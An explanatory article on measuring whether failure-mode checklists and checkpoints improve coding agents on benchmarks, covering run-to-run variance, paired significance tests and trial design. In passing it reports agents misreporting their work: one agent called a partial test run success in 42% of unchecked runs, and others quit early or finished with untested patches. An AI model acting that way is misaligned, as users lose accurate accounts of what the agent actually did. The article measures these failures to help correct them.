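A team can discourage an agent from giving up early by making a "failed" report harder to submit before the agent has made real attempts at a repair. The harness accepts the report immediately if its own counter shows that the agent has used its repair budget. If attempts remain, the agent has to name an obstacle that the harness can confirm, such as a missing permission, or show that its last two attempts ended in the same error. Otherwise, the harness sends it back to work once. If the agent stops again, the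 harness accepts the report and records the number of unused attempts, so the user can see how early it stopped.

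## Measuring whether the checks help

The most direct way to test mid-run checks is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without them. Cemri and colleagues did this under two harnesses. The agent solved more tasks with the checks in both cases, but the experiments were too small to show how much the list of failure modes contributed.

### AdaMAST's results

The table shows how many SWE-bench Verified Mini tasks each version of the agent solved.

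| Version | SWE-agent with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No added checks | 25 of 50 (50%) | 96 of 150 (64.0%) |
| Checkpoints with free-text reflection | 30 of 50 (60%) | Not tested |
| Checkpoints with the MAST list | 34 of 50 (68%) | 101 of 150 (67.3%) |
| Checkpoints with the AdaMAST list | 35 of 50 (70%) | 106 of 150 (70.7%) |

Cemri and colleagues ran each SWE-agent version once. The Claude Code figures combine three rounds of the same 50 tasks. The AdaMAST version beat the unmodified agent in every round, by five tasks, four tasks and one task.

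In Claude Code, a round of 50 tasks cost between $24.58 and $27.24 in each of the three versions, and the median run took only 36 seconds longer with AdaMAST than without checks. Each SWE-agent version cost between $24 and $28. These totals exclude the cost of building the AdaMAST list, which a team pays once for each system.

### What each comparison isolates

The three SWE-agent versions with reflection used the same checkpoints, instructions and submit gate. They differed only in what the agent compared its work with, so each step in the table has a separate meaning:

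- From 25 to 30 tasks: the effect of pausing, summarising the work and reflecting on it, together with the gate.
- From 30 to 34: the effect of replacing free-text reflection with a general list of failures.
- From 34 to 35: the effect of replacing the general list with one derived from the agent's own traces.

The Claude Code experiment did not test checkpoints without a list of failure modes, so its gain of 6.7 percentage points combines the effects of the hooks, the repair attempts, the reporting rule and the list. Only the comparison between MAST and AdaMAST isolates the effect of the list's content, and the difference was five runs out of 150.

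A third experiment included the missing control. Cemri and colleagues ran Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 on 133 hard questions from OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions that require calculations from documents. They compared two versions with the same review and repair steps, only one of which had a list of 15 codes derived from 50 earlier runs. The version with the list answered 69 questions correctly, compared with 59 for the version without it.

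Both versions answered the same 49 questions correctly and the same 54 incorrectly. The version with the list correctly answered 20 questions that the other got wrong, and the version without it correctly answered 10 that the other got wrong. If the list made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about 10% of the time (p ≈ 0.10).

The advantage also depended on how exact an answer had to be. When the scoring allowed an error of up to 5%, the totals were 85 and 84. The list may therefore have helped the agent more with getting the last digits right than with finding the right calculation. The experiment had no version without the review and repair steps, so it doesn't show whether those steps help on their own.

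### How much could be chance

An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the model's output, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

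Cemri and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for SWE-agent, but its runs still varied. In one example, two runs on a Django task began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

For two resolution rates p₁ and p₂, each from n independent runs, the approximate 95% margin of error on the difference is

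1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Applied to the AdaMAST results, this gives:

| Comparison | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent: AdaMAST list and no checks | 20 points | ±19 |
| SWE-agent: AdaMAST list and free text | 10 points | ±19 |
| SWE-agent: AdaMAST list and MAST list | 2 points | ±18 |
| Claude Code: AdaMAST list and no checks | 6.7 points | ±11 |
| Claude Code: AdaMAST list and MAST list | 3.3 points | ±10 |

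Only the first difference is larger than its margin, and only slightly. But the formula assumes all the runs are independent, and they are not.

### Why the same tasks change the calculation

Every version attempted the same tasks. Some were easy for all of them and some were too hard for any. Jarmak gives the variance of the average difference per task as

Var(d̄) = (s_x² + s_y² − 2 Cov(x, y)) / n

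where s_x² and s_y² are the variances of the two versions' scores and n is the number of tasks. The covariance, Cov(x, y), is positive when both versions tend to succeed on the same tasks. A paired analysis subtracts this shared variation, so it can detect smaller differences.

For pass-or-fail results, the usual paired analysis is McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that exactly one of the two versions solved. The SWE-agent totals limit its possible results. Nine of the 50 tasks were not solved by any version, so the unmodified agent also failed at least nine of the 15 tasks that the AdaMAST version failed. The AdaMAST version therefore failed at most six tasks that the unmodified agent solved.

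| Tasks lost with the checks | Tasks gained | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.05 |

Even in the least favourable case, the full gain of ten tasks would be fairly unlikely to occur by chance. The same reasoning gives a p-value between 0.06 and 0.33 for the AdaMAST list's five-task advantage over free text. The p-value for its one-task advantage over MAST is 1 in every case. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for the SWE-agent setup as a whole than for any particular list.

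The 150 Claude Code runs per version cover only 50 tasks, so they provide less information about other tasks than 150 runs on different tasks would. Counting repeated samples as independent understates the error, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models.

The Claude Code experiment had at least 22 tasks that all three versions solved in every round, and five that none of them ever solved. The whole difference between the versions therefore comes from at most 23 tasks. On those, the agent succeeded in 30 of 69 runs without checks, 35 with MAST and 40 with AdaMAST.

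Another way to estimate the uncertainty is to use the gap in each round. Gaps of 10, 8 and 2 points average 6.7, with a 95% margin of about ±10. This margin covers variation between rounds on the same tasks, but not how the gap might differ on other tasks.

### How many runs would be enough

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

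n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. To distinguish 64.0% from 70.7%, that is about 760 runs per version, or 15 rounds of 50 tasks instead of three. At $0.53 per run, this would cost about $400 per version. Distinguishing MAST's 67.3% from AdaMAST's 70.7% would take about 3,000 runs per version.

Fewer runs are enough if the question is only about these 50 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between scores on 500 tasks. With 50 tasks of similar variability, the standard deviation would be √10 times as large, or about 4.7 points. About eight rounds per version would then be enough to detect a gain of 6.7 points, but the result might not hold for other tasks.

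A small study that finds a significant effect is also likely to overestimate it, because only an unusually large result reaches significance in a small study. Jarmak describes a more extreme case, in which one version of an agent led another by 0.054 on five tasks after a single run. Most of this lead came from one task, where the advantage was 0.300. After three runs per version, the overall lead had shrunk to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task had disappeared.

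### Whether the list works as proposed

Cemri and colleagues suggest that the AdaMAST list helped Claude Code by reducing failures to verify its work. They name two such failures, B.6 (the agent runs no relevant tests after an edit) and B.8 (it ignores import or syntax errors). But in the one round they analysed, these failures decreased by the same amount with MAST as with AdaMAST.

| Code | No checks | MAST | AdaMAST |
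|---|---|---|---|
| B.6 Skipped verification | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B.8 Ignored import or syntax errors | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B.3 Overbroad patch | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| B.2 No test updates | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| All codes | 51 | 36 | 48 |
| Tasks solved | 30 | 34 | 35 |

The counts are also very small. A difference as large as four runs in 50 against one in 50 would occur by chance about a third of the time.

The AdaMAST list doesn't do better in the other rows either. The total number of failures fell much further with MAST, and so did the count for B.3, the strongest warning sign of a failed run. Yet the AdaMAST version solved one more task, so the number of failures GPT-5 found in the traces is a poor guide to which list works better.

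The wording of the two lists probably didn't bias GPT-5 towards either one, because the researchers removed the codes' names and numbers from the traces before GPT-5 read them. After that, the traces were similar in length across all three versions.

The SWE-agent results show a clearer change in one kind of failure. Unclean patch contents, such as leftover files, was the main failure code in 13 runs without checks and in none with AdaMAST. Inadequate testing remained about as common, with 12 runs without checks and 14 with AdaMAST. A script that lists the changed files could probably have achieved much of this clean-up, and it is unclear how much the clean-up raised the score.

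Cemri and colleagues also classified the main problem in the nine tasks that no SWE-agent version solved. It was poor verification in six tasks when the agent ran without checks, six with free text, one with MAST and three with AdaMAST. Naming failures may therefore direct the agent's attention to verification, but again there is no sign that the AdaMAST list did this better than MAST.

### More reliable successes or newly solved tasks

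According to Cemri and colleagues, AdaMAST made Claude Code more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. No task went from three failures without checks to three successes with them.

However, the number of tasks solved in all three rounds rose only from 27 to 28. That accounts for a net three of the ten additional successes, and the other seven came from tasks that the agent still solved only once or twice in three attempts. The checks seem to have raised the agent's chance of solving such tasks, but not enough for it to solve many of them reliably.

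Two measures help separate these effects. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a single-attempt success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In the AdaMAST experiment, the single-attempt rate rose by 6.7 percentage points, but pass^3 rose only from 54% to 56%. This improvement helps a team that runs its agent once per task but does little for one that needs the same task to succeed every time.

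### Named codes compared with prose

A list might help because it divides failures into named codes, or simply because it tells the agent what tends to go wrong. In their TheoremQA searches, Cemri and colleagues compared named codes with a prose summary and with excerpts from traces, running each three times.

| Form | Accuracy in each search | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Named codes | 56.7%, 60.0%, 53.3% | 56.7% |
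| Prose summary | 56.7%, 70.0%, 56.7% | 61.1% |
| Excerpts from traces | 50.0%, 53.3%, 66.7% | 56.7% |

Prose did better than codes, but this result comes from a single search. It gives no reason to prefer codes, though they could have a modest advantage at checkpoints. Named codes are still useful in practice because a team can count how often each one is triggered and link it to a particular repair.

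The experiment in which two Qwen3.5 models judged finished attempts raises doubts about how much a list helps a model recognise failure. On TheoremQA, their balanced accuracy was already 0.90 and 0.85 without a list, and adding one changed these scores by less than 0.03. On Terminal-Bench, the list made no difference or slightly lowered the score.

At a checkpoint, the list may help mainly by prompting the agent to do something, such as run another test.

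### Evidence from newer models

GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 both date from 2025, and no independent team appears to have repeated the AdaMAST checkpoint experiments on a later model. Cemri and colleagues report in a version of the paper for ICML 2026, which calls the system ATLAS, that their lists also beat free-text reflection when a separate model did the reviewing. That variation is useful, but it comes from the same team and benchmark.

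Related work suggests that the benefit may shrink as models improve. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) describes a tool that turns a developer's repeated corrections into written guidance for Claude Code. In one test on a purpose-built project, the guidance raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by 66.7 points on tasks that involved the project's conventions. It raised the rate by only 5.6 points (95% interval −2.8 to 13.9) for Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model that already followed most of the conventions. These figures don't apply to AdaMAST, because project conventions are easier to put into a rule than the causes of bugs, but a list of known failure modes could become redundant in the same way.

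In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) tested two Gemini models on 40 bug-fixing tasks held out from development. One version of the agent received text rules learned from earlier failures. Another received changes to the harness's code, including a stop check. The check let the agent finish only if it had changed something, the edited Python files compiled, and a test run had succeeded since the last edit.

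| Version | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Text rules | 1 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Changes to the harness | 16 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

The text rules changed the result by one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. Although one rule forbade the agent to finish with an empty or untested patch, the share of Gemini 3.8 Flash runs that ended this way rose from 15% to 30% on the 20 Django tasks.

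The changes to the harness made a large difference, but besides the stop check they included shorter tool outputs and better management of the conversation. Those two changes alone could have had a large effect, because the original agent often used up its 12 turns rereading long files. As with LangChain's improved agent, the stop check's share of the gain is unknown.

### A trial that could settle the question

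A team can answer the question for its own agent with a trial that adds one part of the setup at a time.

| Version | What the agent gets | What a comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No checks | Its normal instructions and tools | – |
| 2. Checkpoints only | Reviews, repair attempts and a final report, but no list | The review process |
| 3. Placebo list | The same, plus a list about an unrelated kind of work | Having any list |
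| 4. General list | The same, with MAST as the list | Relevant failure modes |
| 5. Own list | The same, with a list from the agent's traces | Fitting the list to the agent |

A team that can run only three versions should run the first, second and fifth. The placebo is worth adding if the team's own list appears to help. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a study in which randomly chosen rules for coding agents worked about as well as rules people selected. A placebo list should match the real one in length and format, since a longer prompt can itself change the agent's behaviour.

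The evaluation tasks should come from the team's own code and have tests that fail before the correct fix and pass after it. They must also be different from the tasks used to build the list of failure modes. *AgentGuard* (2026), for example, drew its rules from failures on 282 tasks and used 100 others for evaluation. If a task has several traces, they must all go into the same group, either for building the list or for evaluation.

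The versions being compared should all start from the same commit, with the same model, tools, time limit and spending limit. Reviews and repairs count toward those limits. The team should run all versions during the same period and mix their order, so that a change to the model or a slow server doesn't affect only one of them.

If the checks cost noticeably more, the comparison also needs an agent without checks that can spend the same amount on extra attempts. Shah and Kathrotia made a comparison of this kind by running the original agent three times per task and choosing one result. This used about twice as many tokens as a single run but still solved only two of 40 tasks.

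**Choosing the number of runs.** With T tasks and m runs per task for each version, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √[(τ² + 2σ²/m) / T]

Here σ² is the average variance between repeated runs of the same task, and τ² is the variance of the checks' true effect across tasks. The results of Bjarnason and colleagues imply that σ² is about 0.11. The table uses τ = 0.2, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in the true effect across tasks, which is a guess until a team has pilot data.

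| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs per version | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 13 points |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 9.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 7 points |
| 300 | 3 | 900 | 5.5 points |

The first row matches the size of the Claude Code experiment, which found a 6.7-point difference. The last two rows show that new tasks are more useful than many repeats of the same ones. Jarmak recommends at least three runs per task, so that a single lucky run doesn't determine the result.

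Running the version without checks twice, as if it were two different versions, is also useful. Giampieri did this and found a difference of 3.3 points between identical setups. If a trial finds a gap that large between two copies of the same agent, a similar gap between two lists of checks is little evidence that one list is better.

**Confirming that the checks took place.** The harness should record each checkpoint and whether the list was in the agent's context. Giampieri's tool offered some guidance as skills whose descriptions were always visible, but Haiku 4.5 opened none of them in 198 attempts. Without a record, a team might conclude that the content was useless even though the agent had never read it. Runs with a missed checkpoint should stay in the main comparison, because the agent will also miss some in normal use.

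**Measuring harm as well as success.** The resolution rate alone can hide damage. If repairs fix 12 wrong patches and break seven correct ones, the result looks like a simple gain of five. A fuller set of measures would be:

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Resolution rate | Run the hidden tests on the final patch |
| False alarms | Count the correct patches in which the last check reports a fault |
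| Broken patches | Count the patches that pass before a repair and fail after it |
| Report accuracy | Compare each claim in the final report with the trace and the test results |
| Cost | Add up the money and time for all runs, including failed ones |

To measure false alarms and broken patches, the harness saves a snapshot before and after each repair at the final check. The team runs the hidden tests on the snapshots after the run, so the agent never sees the results. This doesn't work at earlier checkpoints, where even a good patch may be unfinished, but a person can review a sample of those alarms instead. Some patches will pass the hidden tests and still contain the reported fault, so a person should also review a sample of the supposed false alarms from the final check.

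Report accuracy should be measured separately from the resolution rate because it can improve while that rate stays the same. Measuring it may also take fewer runs. In GPT-5's review, Claude Code reported a partial test run as success in 42% of the runs without checks. A trial with about 75 independent runs per version could detect a drop to 21%. Whoever judges the reports should not know which version produced them.

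Before the trial, the team should write down the smallest gain that would justify the checks and the largest number of broken patches it would accept. It should then calculate the average difference for each task and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. If it compares several lists, it should also correct for multiple comparisons, because one list may look best by luck.

A result compatible with both a useful gain and no gain is inconclusive. The team can then run more tasks, or keep only the parts worth having anyway, such as the required tests and an accurate final report. When the model changes, the team should repeat at least the comparison between checkpoints with and without the list, since the new model may no longer make the mistakes the list describes.
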